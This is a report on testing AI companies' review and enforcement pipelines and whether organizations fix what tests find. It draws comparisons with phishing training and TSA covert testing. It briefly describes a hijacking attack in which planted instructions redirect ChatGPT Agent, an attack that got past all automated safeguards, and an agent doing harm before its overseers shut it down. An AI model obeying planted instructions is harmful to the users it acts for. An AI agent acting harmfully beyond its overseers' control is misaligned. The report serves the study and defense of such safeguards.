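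Testing the parts separately can also make a weakness look harmless. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which planted instructions redirect an AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In a review pipeline, a case summary that omits some details and an approver who reads only summaries might each seem a minor problem, but together they could lead the approver to miss a detail that should have changed the decision.

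End-to-end tests can also mislead, because a strong layer can hide a weak one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model refused every request in a test about evading biological screening when OpenAI's full safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused when the separate classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time even without the classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would have seen perfect results throughout and missed that the early version's refusals depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

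A company can run far fewer end-to-end tests than component tests, because each end-to-end test takes time from reviewers, investigators and the control team. Once staff learn that a case was a test, they may also handle the next case differently. Twenty end-to-end tests a year would be ambitious for many companies.

If eight of 20 end-to-end cases end in the right action, the 95% interval for the overall success rate runs from 19% to 64%. Component tests with 60 seeded cases at each of the five stages would narrow that to between about 30% and 50%, but only if the stages connect as the multiplication assumes. The end-to-end cases can check that assumption. If the component tests predict 39% and only two of the 20 cases succeed, chance is a poor explanation, because a result that bad would occur about once in 200 tries if the prediction were right. The testers should then look for a hand-off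 that no component test covered. If 15 of the 20 succeed, the end-to-end cases may have been too easy, or staff may be using an informal route, such as messaging an investigator they know.

### What OpenAI means by "end-to-end"

In June 2025, before it released ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI announced "end-to-end red teaming" of its biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes this as experts trying to get past all of the company's defenses, as a determined and well-resourced adversary might. Most red teamers can't judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience breaking AI safeguards, so OpenAI paired them for the most sophisticated tests.

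In this usage, the path ends when a dangerous answer reaches the user or a safeguard stops it. It doesn't include what might follow, such as human review, a ban or a call to the police. OpenAI describes human review as part of its defenses. It wrote that experience with earlier products had helped it "work out the kinks in our human review workflows", but didn't say what the kinks were.

OpenAI has published at least one result that covers human review. During the red teaming of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement pipeline. Every tester active on those days ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff reviewed the accounts by hand and banned them. This process test showed that the software, the queue and the reviewers were connected and could produce a ban.

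The account is four sentences long and leaves out most of what a tester would want to know. OpenAI doesn't state how many accounts there were, how long they waited or whether the reviewers knew about the test, and it doesn't mention any harmless accounts for comparison. If all 16 biologists in one of the red-teaming campaigns were active, a perfect result would rule out only miss rates above about 17%. The cases were probably easy to catch, since professional testers who spend hours asking about biological weapons leave much clearer evidence than someone who asks one careful question a week. Adding 20 accounts of real virologists and recording the time of each decision would have made the same two days far more informative.

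Two later documents add no result of this kind. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI again describes "careful end-to-end testing", but the results cover the model, the monitors and attacks by outside teams. AISI found one attack that got past every automated layer. OpenAI wrote that developing it would in practice have set off many flags and eventually led to a ban, but this was a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testing. That was reasonable, for the same reason that a separate ban evaluation is, but the test therefore showed only that flags appear, not that anybody acts on them. In the GPT-6 Astra card, "end-to-end performance" refers to the automated monitors working together. The card says that some accounts may get a manual review but reports no test of that review.

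The gap matters because OpenAI relies on enforcement to argue that its product is safe. The company accepts that someone may find a new way past the automated layers, but considers the remaining risk small partly because people who try may get banned. The Wall Street Journal's report offers some support, since OpenAI had suspended the accounts of the users who asked about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI also expects that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent questions. If so, a two-day review could still be fast enough, though not for a man who mentions Friday. But nobody can check that without knowing how long reviews take and how many dangerous accounts they miss.

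### Looking for unsafe decisions

Someone has to choose what to test in both component and end-to-end tests. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for choosing by looking for unsafe decisions and broken feedback. It comes from an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the model holds that most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions among parts that each work as designed.

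*RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out why each might happen, and turn the answers into safety requirements. A control structure shows who directs whom and what information comes back.

Take the moment when a reviewer has the fired man's conversation open and must decide whether to escalate it to an investigator. The losses to prevent are an attack that the company had evidence of, and a needless police visit to somebody harmless. In the control structure, a policy team gives rules to the reviewer, who passes cases to an investigator, who recommends referrals. Information should also travel the other way, so that the reviewer learns what became of each case and the policy team learns where its rules don't fit. STPA then considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

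| How escalation can be unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | The reviewer dismisses the man's conversation | The screen shows only his latest messages, without the question about the guard | Show the earlier messages before a reviewer can dismiss a case |
| It happens when it does harm | The man is a novelist, and an investigator reads weeks of his private drafts | The reviewer never heard that investigators had closed 30 similar cases | Tell reviewers the outcome of every escalation |
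| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The reviewer bans the man first, and the case never reaches an investigator | The software closes a case as soon as a ban goes through | Keep the case open after a ban until an investigator has read it |
| It ends too soon or goes on too long | The reviewer's shift ends before an investigator picks up the case | Nobody is responsible for a case between the two | Keep the reviewer's team responsible until an investigator accepts it |

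In the ban example, nobody breaks a rule and no software malfunctions. The reviewer bans a man who deserves it, and the program tidies up a finished case. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, where a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop works properly.

Feedback is the main thing STPA adds to a list of stages. A list runs in one direction, from the flag to the police, so a tester who works from it has no reason to ask whether reviewers learn when a case they dismissed turns out badly. Each row of the table also suggests a test. For the ban row, the control team could seed a case that deserves both a ban and an investigation and check whether it gets both.

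### An AI lab as a control structure

Researchers have applied STPA to AI for several years. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to text-to-image software and found hazards in how people build and use such software, without needing details of the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied it to an AI tool for safety analysis and counted the on-call engineer as part of the system. One hazard it identified was the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors.

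*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) contains the application closest to a review pipeline. It models a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, with a control structure made up of an oversight team, an engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts down the agent only after it has done something harmful. The team may have seen the danger but been delayed by the company's decision procedure, or the warning may have sat in a queue. OpenAI's slow response to the alert in the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern.

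Carlucci and colleagues also read AI companies' published safety frameworks as if they were design documents, looking for duties assigned to no one. They found four, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a model. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use but no one who could cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these duties internally. A tester inside the company can find out in an afternoon by asking who has the authority and then asking that person to confirm it.

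This evidence shows that the method identifies plausible hazards, but not how many are real. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents that didn't describe any particular company, and they expect other analysts to draw a different structure and find different hazards. A company could test the method by having one team use STPA and another use a plain list of stages, then running seeded cases to count how many of each team's predicted failures occur.

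### Failures that nobody put on the list

A critic could object that complex organizations fail through combinations nobody foresaw, so a test plan built from a list of stages will confirm that the listed parts work but miss the next disaster. Majumdar and colleagues similarly criticize model-only red teaming for overlooking what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute takes the objection further, arguing that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm at all. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The authorities concentrated on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends a sociotechnical risk assessment, which starts from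 the harm and maps all the people, organizations and technology that help to produce or prevent it. For the fired man, that map would include his former employer, his family and the local police, none of whom appear in the company's list of stages. The essay relies on examples and doesn't show that such assessments lead to fewer deaths, and a better levee still protects against flooding even if other problems remain.

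Gradual drift is probably the hardest problem to detect from a list of safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues describe how several safeguards can weaken together when staff are busy and nothing has gone wrong for a while. People grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of work grows. Each decision is reasonable, and every weakened safeguard remains on the list.

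If each of the five stages in the earlier example gets worse by five percentage points, the share of cases that end in the right action falls from 39% to 28%. Nobody would worry about one stage's detection score falling from 54 to 51 out of 60 seeded cases. In a test of 20 end-to-end cases, successes would fall from about eight to six, which is no more alarming. Multiplying the stage results together reveals the decline sooner, but it still needs about 100 cases per stage in each round for an even chance of telling such a fall from luck.

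The objection is right that a list can't be complete and that passing every test on it proves little about other kinds of failure. It is a weaker argument against using lists at all, because some of the failures on record were simple. Allan Brooks's emails never got a proper answer, and a banned user opened a new account. A tester working down a list of stages would have had good reason to test for both. Repeated tests can also reveal a decline whose cause nobody predicted, provided the company keeps the cases comparable and reruns them after every major change, such as a new model or a reorganization.

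Testers can look beyond the list. Support agents, contractors and police officers will map the pipeline differently from its managers, and the places where their maps differ are good places to test. Testers can also run a few end-to-end cases without a script. Someone playing the fired man's sister, told only to get a person at the company to look at his account, may try a route that nobody thought to include.

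## Do organizations fix what the tests find?

Organizations often agree with a test's findings but leave the weakness unfixed for years. The longest public record comes from US airports, where government testers found problems in baggage screening in 2009, 2014 and 2022. AI companies haven't published anything similar about their review queues, so the evidence has to come from interviews, phishing tests and airport screening tests.

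Some repairs are fast, like OpenAI's one-day fix of the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But a software flaw usually has an obvious owner, and fixing it doesn't require a manager to admit a bad decision or a team to work differently.

### Resistance, mediocrity and inertia

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included company staff, outsourced testers and five university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews point to three obstacles.

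The first obstacle to fixing what tests find is resistance. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch. One tester said of managers, "They want the blue team to win," meaning the defenders. The tester's team had got into a weather forecasting system through a back door and paused its sensors. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. Managers ordered the tester's team to stop.

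Mediocrity means doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, so harms not on the list went untested. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, "but we'll aim to be the second ...", because regulators would probably go after somebody worse.

Testers who know a system too well, and talk to its developers every day, tend to look for flaws where the developers would look. One manager told testers to skip any attack already described online, assuming the engineers had already fixed it, but the only way to confirm a fix is to try the attack again.

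Seventeen interviews can show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are, especially since some participants recruited others. Ren and colleagues also didn't count how many findings the companies fixed, and their interviewees tested models rather than review procedures. Companies might resist the findings of a process test more strongly, because a finding about escalation may concern a senior manager's decision. But procedures are often easier to change than models. For example, a company can tell reviewers to keep a case open after a ban without delaying a product launch.

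### Does more training help?

When a test catches people making mistakes, organizations usually train them. The best evidence on whether this works comes from training against phishing, in which criminals email people to trick them into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. On average, the trained groups fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message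 about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the mandatory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

One reason is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who started one but didn't finish. The lesson may work, or careful people may be more likely to finish it.

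*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that compared training with a change to the email program. The researchers worked with a company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees were shown a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the other half, which clicked 3,087 times. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have given people a false sense of security.

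The same experiment also tested warnings by showing a third of the employees a short notice above each fake email that it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer than the 3,964 clicks in an equally large group without warnings. A longer notice that listed the reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better. The reduction would be smaller in real use, because the notice appeared on every fake email, whereas a real filter would miss some attacks and put warnings on harmless messages.

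A later study from ETH Zurich, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), examined which parts of phishing training work. According to Ho and colleagues, it found that training had a small benefit, but employees did just as well if they only got an email warning them about the consequences of failing again. A reminder may therefore provide most of the benefit of training.

These results support changing what people see when they make a decision. If reviewers miss slow-building threats, showing them the user's earlier messages is more promising than training them to be vigilant. The comparison with phishing is imperfect, though. A phishing email interrupts a nurse who is doing other work, while judging conversations is a reviewer's whole job, so reviewers would probably pay more attention to training than nurses do.

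A company can run its own experiment to find out whether training or a better screen reduces misses more. It could give a quarter of its reviewers training, a quarter a screen that shows more history, a quarter both and a quarter neither, and send them all the same seeded cases. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of the cases with neither change, 36% with training, 22% with the new screen and 20% with both. The screen would then account for nearly all of the improvement. Detecting an effect as large as the screen's takes about 225 readings in total, which is feasible if several reviewers read each case.

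### Airport weaknesses that stayed open

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags at about 450 airports. The inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), sends covert testers to try to get past the screening. In 2015, then Inspector General Roth told senators he hoped that the days of TSA "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, told Congress that all four rounds of covert tests from 2014 onward had found weaknesses.

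| Report | What the testers examined | Recommendations | Closed by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Screening of checked baggage | 5 | 4 |
| September 2015 | Body scanners and the staff who use them | 1 | 1 |
| September 2017 | Checkpoints at 20 airports | 8 | 1 |
| February 2019 | Access to secure areas at nine airports | 6 | 0 |

TSA agreed with all 19 recommendations in the first, third and fourth reports but had completed only five. It had only had four months to work on the newest six, so the 2017 row is more worrying.

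A closed recommendation doesn't prove that the weakness was fixed. TSA spent $540 million on baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training between 2009 and 2014, but the 2014 tests found no improvement. It then closed four of the five recommendations from 2014. Yet DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported problems with the screeners, the procedures and the equipment. The detailed results are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether screeners missed fewer threats or the testers had become better at hiding them.

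TSA also tests itself, and it acted no faster on its own findings. GAO's *Aviation Security* describes a process that TSA set up in 2015 to deal with weaknesses affecting the whole system. TSA's testers submitted nine, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them. It sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. GAO (2019) found that all nine were still open in June 2019. GAO (2008) had already reported that TSA had no systematic way to make sure anyone considered its testers' recommendations.

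TSA accepted all nine recommendations in the 2019 report. It reviewed its testing program and concluded that the results were too unreliable for a national analysis, which meant the agency had been running covert tests for years without being able to tell whether its screeners were improving. In 2020 it replaced the program with one designed to track detection rates over time.

The most recent dispute is about whether the people responsible for fixing a problem knew what it was. In November 2025, the inspector general issued a classified report on covert tests at checkpoints. The testers had questioned a new policy that lets passengers keep their shoes on. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, DHS classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, and TSA's leaders were not among them. DHS had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do,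 but by March 4, 2026 the inspector general had received no answer. Kristi Noem, the DHS secretary until that month, had testified that the department had already carried out every recommendation, but the inspector general wrote that he had seen no evidence of this.

DHS and TSA called the report misleading and said they had taken all the recommended steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They also cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the shoe policy was safe. The number of tests is weak evidence without the results. The agencies may have taken the recommended steps, but an inspector can't confirm that without documents.

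A detailed report of such findings could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep it secret. AI companies can make the same argument about weaknesses in their safeguards. But a company that restricts a report still has to give it to the people who will fix the problem. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring at least reached executives with the power to act.

### What makes a finding usable?

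Suppose a test of the violent-threat queue shows that reviewers missed eight of 20 slow-building threats, and that in six of those eight cases the reviewer never opened the earlier messages, which were two clicks away. A useful report includes that detail instead of just telling reviewers to be more careful, which gives nobody a specific task. It also names the manager who can change the screen, gives a date and describes the retest that will determine whether the change worked.

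Testers have to get the cause of a failure right, or the company will fix the wrong thing. In 2014 TSA had no process for finding out why its baggage equipment failed tests. GAO later found that airport testers recorded the causes of screeners' failures inconsistently.

Deadlines for fixing problems should have consequences when they are missed. GAO recommended that TSA set a date for each step and define what happens when an office misses one. At an AI company, an overdue finding could go automatically to a board member. The board member should also get the original report, because the head of the review team has an interest in calling the test unrealistic. That objection may be correct, so they should be able to respond in writing but not change the findings.

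The retest should use mostly new scenarios. If reviewers now miss 5% of the old cases but still miss 35% of new ones with the same hidden pattern, they have learned the old cases without getting better at recognizing the threat. A few old cases are still useful for checking that a later software update hasn't undone the fix. Like the first test, the retest needs harmless cases.

A small retest can easily make a fix look successful when it wasn't. If reviewers missed eight of 20 cases before the fix and three of 20 new cases after it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Testers need about 50 cases in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 15%.

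### When scores improve but safety does not

Staff can learn to recognize tests. GAO found that a TSA test coordinator was sometimes at the checkpoint during covert tests, which may have warned the screeners. Defense Daily reported that in the 2000s, TSA officials who had heard about undercover tests sent field staff descriptions of the testers' methods and of one tester.

If the same three specialists write every seeded case, the people who review conversations may learn the writers' habits and recognize the cases without a tip-off. To check for this, the company can have outsiders write a second batch and ask independent experts to confirm that the two batches are equally difficult. If reviewers catch 90% of the regular cases and 60% of the outsiders' cases, much of the regular score probably comes from recognizing the writers.

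Managers can also improve a score by making the test easier. At UC San Diego Health, replacing the vacation email with the Outlook one would have cut the failure rate by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. A company that reports only its click rate could do this by accident. The same can happen with seeded cases, so a company should judge progress only on cases of equal difficulty, or use a control group as the hospital did.

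Targets for repairs have a similar problem. If a company requires teams to close 95% of findings within 90 days, a team can close one by rewriting a policy that nobody reads or by labeling the weakness an "accepted risk". Accepting a risk is sometimes the right decision, for example if a repair would delay every urgent case to prevent one rare mistake. But the company should record who accepted the risk and when that person will reconsider it. It should count a finding as fixed only after the repair passes a retest.

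### Who should run the tests?

| Tester | Access | Main threat to independence | What the tester can do if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Live queues, records and staff | Shares managers with the people it tests | Go to the board, if the rules allow it |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the client for payment and future work | Often little, if the contract forbids publication |
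| Regulator or inspector | Whatever the law allows, including private records | Political pressure | Demand an answer and, in some cases, impose penalties |
| Campaign group | Public products and report forms | Needs attention and donations | Publish the results |

Hiring outsiders does not by itself make a test independent. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, the two outsourced testers described most bluntly the pressure to let the defenders win. One said that by the fifth day of testing his boss had hinted that he should do so. University researchers, by contrast, described taking their findings directly to regulators.

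Independent testers also have less access. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could publish its test of OpenAI's report form without asking anyone, but it couldn't see whether a reviewer had read the reports. An internal team could have checked in minutes. It makes sense for the internal team to run frequent tests and for an outside group to repeat a sample of them each year with its own cases. The outside group should report to the board, and its contract should guarantee the right to publish a summary.

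Cooperation between an organization and researchers can produce unwelcome results, as it did at UC San Diego Health. The hospital ran phishing tests, and its staff analyzed the anonymized data with university researchers. Together they published their conclusion that the hospital's training was of little use.

### What will auditors have to check?

From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit of companies that train the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company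 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers some human procedures. Each company must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it responds to critical incidents and makes sure staff follow the framework. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and its own framework, and must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. This assessment could reveal that nobody has the power to restrict a model outside working hours.

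But the law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Tumbler Ridge attack fell below that threshold. An auditor could therefore examine how a company handles users who ask about biological weapons and never open the queue for ordinary threats of violence. The law also doesn't require the auditor to plant a case or run a drill. A company that promises little in its framework will comply more easily than one that promises monthly tests.

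The audits under the EU's Digital Services Act cover more everyday work. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check how a platform handles reports of illegal content and complaints about its decisions, along with any commitments it has made under codes of conduct. The Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and doesn't let platforms leave them entirely to software, so the auditor has to look at what people do.

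If the audit result is not fully positive, the Act gives the platform one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. The repair itself may take much longer. The next year's audit can serve as a retest, but only if the auditor tries new cases instead of checking that the platform has changed its written procedure. These rules cover an AI chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large service.
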